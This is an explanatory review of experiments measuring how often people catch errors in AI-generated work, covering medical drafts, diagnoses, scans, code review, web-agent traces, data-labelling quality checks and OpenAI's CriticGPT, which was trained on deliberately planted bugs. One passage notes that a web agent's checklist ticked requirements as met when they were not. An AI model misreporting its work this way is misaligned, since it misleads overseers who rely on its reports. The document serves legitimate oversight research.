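PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI-written replies to patient messages, including four with errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and each error got past at least 13 doctors. Only one doctor corrected all four.

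Many doctors who missed an error had still edited the draft. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35 to 45 per cent of the 20 doctors, or seven to nine, sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four of them must have changed something else and left the error in. A clinic that assumed every edited draft had been checked would have counted those as successful reviews.

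Neither account makes clear whether Biro and colleagues wrote the errors themselves or picked drafts in which the AI model had made them. Either way, the catch rate is based on only four errors, and four different ones might have given a much higher or lower rate.

The experiment also doesn't show how many misses the AI drafts caused, because no group of doctors answered the same messages without them. Some doctors might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention fell because most of the drafts were sound. That's plausible, but they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, which they would have needed to do to test it.

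In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use, although 95 per cent had just sent at least one draft containing an error.

Neither account gives how long the doctors took. In ordinary use, correcting drafts can take up some of the time AI is meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a real patient portal, where errors and unnecessary details in the drafts could give doctors more editing to do.

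### Diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

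Three assessors, who didn't know which doctors had received flawed advice, scored each doctor's reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors with sound advice also chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with flawed advice.

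These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the "flawed" group was correct. If that group, like the other, chose the right diagnosis 90.5 per cent of the time on the three cases with correct advice, it must have been right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with wrong advice to average 76.1 per cent overall.

Even 62 per cent isn't a catch rate, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The others never saw the errors and could diagnose a case correctly without catching anything, so the wrong advice probably did more damage among those who read it than the overall result shows. The trial also had no group without AI, so it measures only the difference between good and bad advice. Doctors working alone might have done worse than those with good advice.

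A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings help. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to set their expectations. The second was a red, amber or green light and a numerical rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

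The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light also showed doctors which recommendations other models disagreed with, so it did more than remind them to be careful. It may work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because other models can probably spot a wrong answer that someone has substituted for ChatGPT's correct one, but may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself.

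### Scans and tissue samples

A 2023 experiment on mammograms showed how strongly wrong advice can affect specialists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had set them. The first 10 suggestions were always right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

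| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases could not have seen that the experienced radiologists were better at catching its mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, even the experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

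Wrong AI advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they had been without AI. Correct support made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, so the harm from wrong recommendations has to be weighed against how often the AI is right.

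Newer radiology studies have tended to use an AI model's own errors. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, GPT-4 advised radiologists based on a patient's text and images, and the researchers left in its mistakes and hallucinations. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses. Their greater overall accuracy doesn't prove that they caught more errors, because the explanations may instead have persuaded them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected.

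Researchers can also get wrong advice without planting errors by using a weaker AI system. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which people reading chest images had help from ChatGPT-5, which was right 76 per cent of the time, or from ChatGPT-4o, which was right 27 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while ChatGPT-4o saw only the images and basic patient data. Their advice may therefore have differed in more than accuracy, which makes it harder to say why readers accepted one and not the other.

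A good model makes too few natural errors for a study of this kind. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in only 120 (2.3 per cent) of the 5,264 readings they made with its help. Even if the pathologists had accepted all 120 wrong suggestions, accuracy would barely have changed.

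In the same trial, pathologists often failed to benefit from correct suggestions. With the model's help, they confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327 readings and corrected a wrong one in 477. The other 460 readings apparently ended with a wrong diagnosis. The model was wrong in only 120, so in at least 340 the pathologist must have seen a correct suggestion and still made a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers who learn to distrust AI advice could make more of these mistakes, and a catch rate wouldn't show the increase.

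### Code

The most detailed experiment on code is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They took six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, each in Java and in Python, and planted 48 issues by hand. AI reviewed the programs but did not write them.

The reviewers were 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Each reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one, they worked without any AI review. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the last, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written this complete review and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated. There were 72 reviews in all, 24 for each condition:

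| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code with comments, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added few more. They mostly looked at the code ChatGPT had flagged. The extra issues in their reviews tended to be minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a function used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal, which makes every large result wrong.

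ChatGPT's reviews may have made a difference even though the medians were equal. Tufano and colleagues estimated that the effect on a developer's odds of finding an issue was very close to zero, but the estimate has a large standard error. If a developer working alone has a 50 per cent chance of finding an issue, the chance with ChatGPT's review could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent.

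The 50 per cent catch rate is also mainly for untidy code. Only about 14 of the 48 planted issues made a program behave wrongly. The others, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the code did, made the program harder to maintain. Developers disagree about whether such issues are worth reporting, so some may have noticed one and chosen not to report it.

Starting from a review saved no time. Tufano and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of work, roughly 40 minutes per review, and found no significant difference in time between the conditions. Even with the complete review, the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. They also didn't feel more confident.

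The developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. This could mean they trusted it too much or that most of its comments were right. The experiment can't distinguish the two because ChatGPT's reviews included no planted false alarms. A future experiment could add comments that describe faults the code doesn't have and count how many the reviewers delete.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the AI's comments from steering their search and produce the two independent lists that capture-recapture needs, though the developers would probably take longer.

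GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more than 42 per cent of the issues. The results for developers working alone should stay relevant for longer, but they don't cover the newer practice of supervising an agent that writes the code, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment with the made-up label.

### Answers from a web agent

An AI agent that searches the web produces an answer and a trace, which is a long record of the steps it took. A person checking the answer needs the trace to show where the agent went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well traces do this in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool whose agent uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using errors the agent had made itself.

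In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed that the price was an estimate, but none reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three new ways to summarise a trace. Participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong or unproven with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent an average of about seven, five and nine minutes respectively on the wrong answers. Each format came with different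 tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may come from the tasks rather than the format. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original one. Participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. They could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent with the new display. The published percentages and average confidence ratings make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind they judged correctly:

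| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54 per cent of the errors with either display. The whole improvement in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. With the new display, they caught errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the checklist's green ticks may partly explain this confidence, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

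The new display did not make people better at finding errors, but a company that measured only speed, confidence or overall accuracy would consider it a success.

### Error type, experience, time and expectations

Catch rates can also be low when people review human-written work. In a trial by Schroter and colleagues (2008), more than 600 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, received manuscripts with nine major planted errors each. On average, they found fewer than three in the first manuscript, and training made little difference.

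The share of faulty items varied widely between the experiments:

| Study | Reviewers | Faulty items | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 | About 33% |
| Tufano and colleagues, without AI review | 24 reviews by developers | All | 50% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers | 4 of 8 | 54% |

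Catch rates were higher where more of the items were faulty. People may search harder when errors are common, but the tasks, errors and reviewers also differed, so the table can't establish the cause. All the shares of faulty items in the table are far above the 2.3 per cent in the lung pathology trial.

Omissions were the hardest errors for the AI reviewers in Litvak's benchmark, but the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment didn't clearly show the same pattern. Five of the 20 doctors caught the draft that failed to recognise ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any one of the others, including the misspelt medicine and the outdated vaccine advice. With 20 doctors and four errors, a difference of two isn't evidence either way. More worryingly, the doctors missed two medical emergencies about as often as a spelling mistake. Tufano and colleagues also found that the severity of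 an issue had no detectable effect on whether developers found it. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers who miss small errors will at least catch the dangerous ones.

**Experience.** The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes more false agreement with AI among junior trainees and non-specialists. But years of experience made no detectable difference among Tufano and colleagues' developers, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen programs that needed no specialist knowledge. Experience probably helps most when it lets a reviewer form an independent judgement that a beginner can't, as with a mammogram. The 20-hour general course in AI didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice, but because all of them had taken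 it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

**Time pressure.** None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had, so none directly measured the effect of time pressure. The developers missed half of the planted issues in reviews that took about 40 minutes. With Magentic-UI's original display, participants spent an average of 252 seconds on the wrong answers they accepted and 271 on those they caught, so they hadn't simply rushed the ones they missed. Many had spent their time on things that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, while the error was somewhere else, so more time would help only if they used it to check the part that contained the error.

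**Expecting errors.** Participants in the Magentic-UI studies knew that results might be wrong, because they had to answer "Is this result correct?" for each one. They still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Dratsch and colleagues first built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions, which may partly explain why the radiologists' catch rates were so low. The traffic-light trial provides the best evidence on warnings because it randomly assigned doctors to the cues. Its warning pointed to particular cases. A general notice that AI can make mistakes gives reviewers much less information, and none of these experiments tested one by itself.

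## Known-answer items in data labelling

Companies test people with planted items most routinely in data labelling. Suppose a company pays people to check its customer-service chatbot's replies against the help pages and mark each one "right" or "wrong". It mixes in some replies that an expert has already labelled, called known-answer items or gold questions, and software compares the labellers' answers with the expert's. Some of these items contain errors and others are correct, so the company can measure both how often labellers catch errors and how often they mark correct replies as wrong.

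*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes known-answer items in its standard procedure for a labelling project. It's hard to tell how closely researchers follow such procedures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. Only 18.7 per cent of the descriptions mentioned whether the labellers had any training, and papers that used people to evaluate models reported the least about quality control. Some researchers may have checked their labellers without reporting it.

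### From the answer key to the queue

An expert first labels a set of replies and writes a short reason for each label. The set needs plenty of wrong replies. If 95 per cent of the chatbot's replies are right and the expert picks replies at random, a labeller who marks everything "right" without reading will score about 95 per cent.

New labellers usually take an entry test of known-answer items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that the test cover the kinds of question in the job and be too hard to pass without understanding the instructions. After the test, known-answer items appear unannounced among ordinary work, and the software keeps a running score.

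*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of how image generators handle words with two meanings, describes the quality controls for a recent labelling project. Labellers had to score at least 85 per cent on the entry test. Each later task had a 10 per cent chance of being a known-answer item, and the system blocked people who got these wrong. It also suspended anyone who labelled an image in under a second, and capped each person at 200 tasks a day. A labeller who reached the cap would see about 20 known-answer items a day, so the project's pool of roughly 2,000 could last 100 such days without a repeat, while a pool of 50 would run out on the third day.

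The right share of known-answer items depends on how many labels each person provides. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, developed for tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of known-answer items should equal the square root of the number of labels. A person who provides 100 labels would therefore get 10 known-answer items (10 per cent), and a person who provides 10,000 would get 100 (1 per cent).

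When a labeller gets a known-answer item wrong, the software can show the right answer and an expert's reason for it. This teaches the labeller but also reveals that the item was a test, so it can't be used to test that person again. CrowdFlower, the platform used for *SemStyle* (2018), never gave anyone the same known-answer item twice, which limited how many tasks each person could do. *SemStyle* therefore added to its known-answer set ordinary items on which three labellers had agreed. This takes little extra work, but it favours easy items, and all three labellers may have made the same mistake.

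Some projects use known-answer items openly to train labellers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that this made the boxes people drew around objects in images 7 per cent more accurate.

### Where to set the pass mark

Someone who guesses on two-way questions gets each one right half the time. Of the 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to five questions, 6 contain at least four right answers, so a guesser passes a mark of four out of five with probability 6/32, or 19 per cent. For eight out of ten, the probability is 56/1,024, or 5 per cent. A stricter or longer test also affects honest labellers:

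| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Labeller who is right 90% of the time fails | Labeller who is right 80% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 8% | 26% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 4% | 37% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 0.2% | 9% |

If the company accepts people who are right 80 per cent of the time, an 80 per cent pass mark is a poor choice, because many of them will fail however long the test is. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, most of them pass and 94 per cent of guessers still fail.

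Repeating a short test also removes good labellers. If the company requires eight out of ten on every new batch of ten items, a labeller who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of failing at least one of the first ten batches. Blocking people after a single wrong answer would be harsher, since a labeller who is right 95 per cent of the time would have a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 items. Keeping a running score over all the items avoids most of these removals.

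Labellers may also aim for the pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeller who earns a bonus for passing. Adding items makes the test more precise, but the labeller can then ease off to just above the mark and still expect to pass. In the model, luck therefore affects who gets the bonus more than it would if effort were fixed, and the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of items. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred items.

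### Generating items from typical mistakes

Experts are slow to produce known-answer items, and natural errors may be too rare to fill half of a test set. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed generating these items automatically. They identified common labelling mistakes, then used a program to alter correct data so that anyone who made one of those mistakes would give the wrong answer.

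Suppose the company notices that its labellers rarely check time limits. A program takes a correct reply that says customers have 30 days to return a purchase, changes "30" to "13" and records "wrong" as the expected label. It also stores an explanation, which the labeller sees after missing the error: "The help page allows 30 days." The feedback therefore addresses the mistake the labeller made. The program can make thousands of such items, so none needs to appear twice.

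This method has the same weaknesses as any mechanical change. The original reply must be right, because changing a wrong one may accidentally correct it. The company also has to include unaltered replies about returns, or labellers will learn to mark every reply with a time limit as wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

If several people label the same items, their accuracy can be estimated without an answer key. The usual method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for use with medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unknown. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* illustrates the method with anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

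The method estimates how often each labeller gives each possible label, depending on the true label. For the chatbot's replies, these estimates are a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives both steps in full.

One step works out how likely each reply is to be wrong, given the current estimates of the labellers' accuracy. Suppose 20 per cent of replies are wrong. Carla catches 90 per cent of wrong replies and flags 5 per cent of sound ones, while Dan and Eve each catch 60 per cent and flag 20 per cent. Carla marks a reply "wrong" and the other two mark it "right". The two possibilities have these weights:

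wrong: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

right: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256

The reply is therefore wrong with probability 0.0288/(0.0288 + 0.0256), or 53 per cent, even though the majority voted "right". Carla's vote counts for more because she rarely marks a right reply as wrong.

The other step re-estimates everyone's accuracy from these probabilities. This reply now counts as 0.53 of a wrong reply that Carla caught and the others missed. Carla's new catch rate is the sum of these fractions over the replies she marked "wrong", divided by their sum over all the replies she labelled. The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

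Like capture-recapture, the method assumes that labellers err independently. If Dan and Eve both misread the returns policy, their agreement makes them look accurate and Carla look careless. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that AI labellers break this assumption because they share training data, and cites a proof that their correlated errors can reverse which label is best. It also cites evidence that even a few known answers improve the estimates considerably. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what people can see and hear in video clips, combines the two approaches. It fixes the labels of its known-answer items and uses each person's score on them as the starting estimate of their accuracy.

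### How the checks fail

Labellers can recognise known-answer items that keep repeating, because ordinary items don't repeat. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* warns that workers can compare notes to identify the tests, then take care only over those.

Some tests are obvious even the first time a labeller sees them, such as an instruction in the middle of a question to select the first option. Liu and colleagues compared these with ordinary-looking known-answer items in an experiment where 90 people chose the better of two AI responses. They split people into those who got every test item right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the rest of the work. The gap was larger with the ordinary-looking items, so those items are better at identifying careful labellers, but the result doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

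**The answer key can be wrong.** In the *SemStyle* project, researchers revised or removed a few items that labellers consistently got "wrong". An OpenAI critic model found errors in training answers that people had rated flawless. Liu and colleagues chose their items with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which response people will prefer. On the tenth of items where it was most certain, it matched the human answer more than 90 per cent of the time in most of the six datasets. If a key is wrong on 10 per cent of items with two possible answers, a perfect labeller scores about 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's choices. Choosing the most certain items also means choosing easy ones, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well someone handles difficult cases.

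Some labelling questions have no single correct answer. Two careful people can disagree about which of two responses is better or whether a joke is offensive. A known-answer item on such a question penalises people for holding a minority view. The Dawid-Skene method has the same problem because it assumes one true answer per item and treats departures from it as noise, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) explains.

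A partial solution is to test comparisons instead of single answers. In *QAScore* (2022), people rated questions that AI systems had written about a passage. Of the 20 questions in each task, 9 were there for quality control, including repeats and deliberately bad questions. Raters can be expected to score a repeated question similarly both times, and a spoiled version lower than the original, even if nobody knows the correct score. The drawback is that these checks take up 45 per cent of the work.

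**The labeller asks an AI model.** Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Stanford GSB reports that in a later survey of about 800 users of Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, nearly a third said they had used a language model for some of their survey work. Neither figure applies directly to labelling, but labellers face a similar temptation.

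Known-answer items are badly suited to catching labellers who use chatbots, because the chatbot may answer them correctly. As early as 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on several text-labelling tasks. A labeller who pastes every item into a chatbot could pass easily. The labels might even be better for many purposes, but a company that wants people to check its chatbot would be paying for checks by another AI model, which might miss the same errors. Known-answer items that current models get wrong would be a better test, though they need replacing as models improve.

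*Auto-Features* (2026), which matches phrases in car adverts to lists of features, openly uses an AI model as the answer key. The model relabelled all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those of 44 annotators. They had planned to flag only people who disagreed with both the model and their peers, but few records had a second human label, so the rule flagged nobody. They then removed two annotators based on the model's labels alone. A manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the task. One had linked "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. Without that review, the method could have removed someone who was right to disagree with the model.

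### Planting errors in labels proposed by a model

Labellers increasingly start from a label an AI model has proposed and correct it if necessary. A company can test them by proposing a wrong label for an item whose correct label it knows.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about public comments on proposed US regulations, did not plant wrong labels when checking its model's labels. One of the researchers reviewed a sample, seeing the model's label for each item, and agreed with 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. That approval rate therefore can't show how careful the check was.

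*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers had written the statements by hand, without AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

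Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in the number itself, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of errors where the proposal gave a real number from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of errors where the proposal broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. These participants had the rules at the bottom of every screen, unlike the AI reviewers in Zietsman's experiments, which missed errors because nobody gave them the relevant rule. Although thousands of people took part, each saw at most seven wrong proposals, so each rate depends on very few tables.

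Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a proposal, while others only had to mark it incorrect. Those with the extra work rejected fewer proposals, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made participants less willing to reject proposals without affecting how well they could tell correct proposals from incorrect ones.

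A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three proposals were all right or all wrong, which suggests that a short run of good or bad proposals doesn't strongly affect how people treat later ones. Attitudes to AI were more closely related to performance. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct proposals. This is a correlation, so making people more sceptical wouldn't necessarily produce the same results.

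Planted errors can't measure how a model's proposals influence people on subjective questions, where no proposal is plainly wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) instead compared the labels of people who saw a model's proposals with those of people who didn't. The 410 participants were no faster with proposals, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Because of this shift, grading the model against the labels of people who had seen its proposals raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

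*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, avoids this by showing the model's label only after the person has chosen one, the order that Tufano and colleagues suggest for code review. An expert then reviews the disagreements. In several cases the model had detected a clue that the person had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

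## Inserted bugs as a test of AI-assisted critique

In AI-assisted critique, an AI critic lists possible errors and a person decides which are real, whereas in data labelling a person accepts or corrects a model's proposed answer. A company that gives its reviewers a critic will want to know whether they catch more errors with it.

It is hard to tell how well an AI critic finds errors when nobody knows which errors exist. An evaluator can check each of the critic's comments, but has to review the work too to find what the critic missed, and may miss the same errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT and why they needed known errors. People's preferences between critiques depend partly on style, and people may be unable to check an obscure comment. Many answers also contain no serious error,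 so they do little to separate good critics from bad ones.

When a bug has been planted, the evaluator can check whether the critique points it out. Raters in the CriticGPT project agreed more often on this kind of question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

### Summaries with deliberate flaws

An earlier OpenAI team had tried this with text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to criticise summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as "Summarize the story's setting." One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft, and the critique pointed out the omission.

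The researchers collected three summaries for each question. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. The misleading summary had to contain a severe flaw that would take readers a long time to find, and its writer recorded the flaw. Six other people then looked for flaws. Each summary had two reviewers, one who worked without help and one who was given eight critiques from the model. The assisted reviewers could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

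| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid flaws reported, average | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries: at least one flaw reported | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that assisted reviewers reported about 50 per cent more flaws in the model's own summaries, where the flaws occurred naturally. This increase alone is ambiguous, because reviewers who accept bad suggestions will also report more flaws. The deliberately misleading summaries help to resolve the ambiguity, because assisted reviewers found the intended flaw more often, and the share of their reports that the summaries' writers judged valid barely changed.

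Each of the two catch rates has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 points. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the intended flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since a person needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and built CriticGPT to help those raters find bugs. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, now an old model, so its scores matter less today than how OpenAI tested it.

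The people who planted the bugs were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python. Each started from a real ChatGPT answer and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that creates *n* separate empty lists:

```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes this line to:

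```python
return [[]] * n
```

The new line looks like a shorter way to do the same thing, but it creates one list and refers to it *n* times. If a program adds an item to one of the lists, the item appears in all of them. The contractor then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

Next, the contractor had an AI critic review the altered code. The bug qualified if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Otherwise, the contractor had to think of a trickier one. This rule is more lenient than the filters in FLAWS, since a critic that finds a given bug 70 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of missing it at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues also didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

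Finally, the same contractor compared three AI critiques of the altered code with their own explanation. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including these:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a trivial complaint?
- Did it describe a problem that didn't exist?

McAleese and colleagues call the first measure critique-bug inclusion. It is a catch rate that requires a critique to identify the right line and give the right reason. The contractors tended to rate their own explanations more generously than independent raters did, so nobody rated their own critique in the final evaluation.

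### Checking the altered code for clues

McAleese and colleagues checked for traces of the editing by training classifiers, which they call discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the bugs had no obvious giveaway. Larger models did better, but this is harder to interpret because they may have detected either traces of editing or the bug itself.

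The classifiers were also a poor guide to what a critic could find. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite gap, where their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw in a critique.

### How the critic learned from planted bugs

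McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT. A model wrote several critiques of each answer, and contractors ranked them. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The paper's figures on text length imply that the training data included about 7,300 altered answers and about 5,700 unaltered ones.

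The researchers also added a search step that runs when the critic is used. It makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, repeats this to build 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

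Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs, although this comparison relied on an automated evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to refer to, which left the reward model with less to learn from.

### AI critics against paid reviewers

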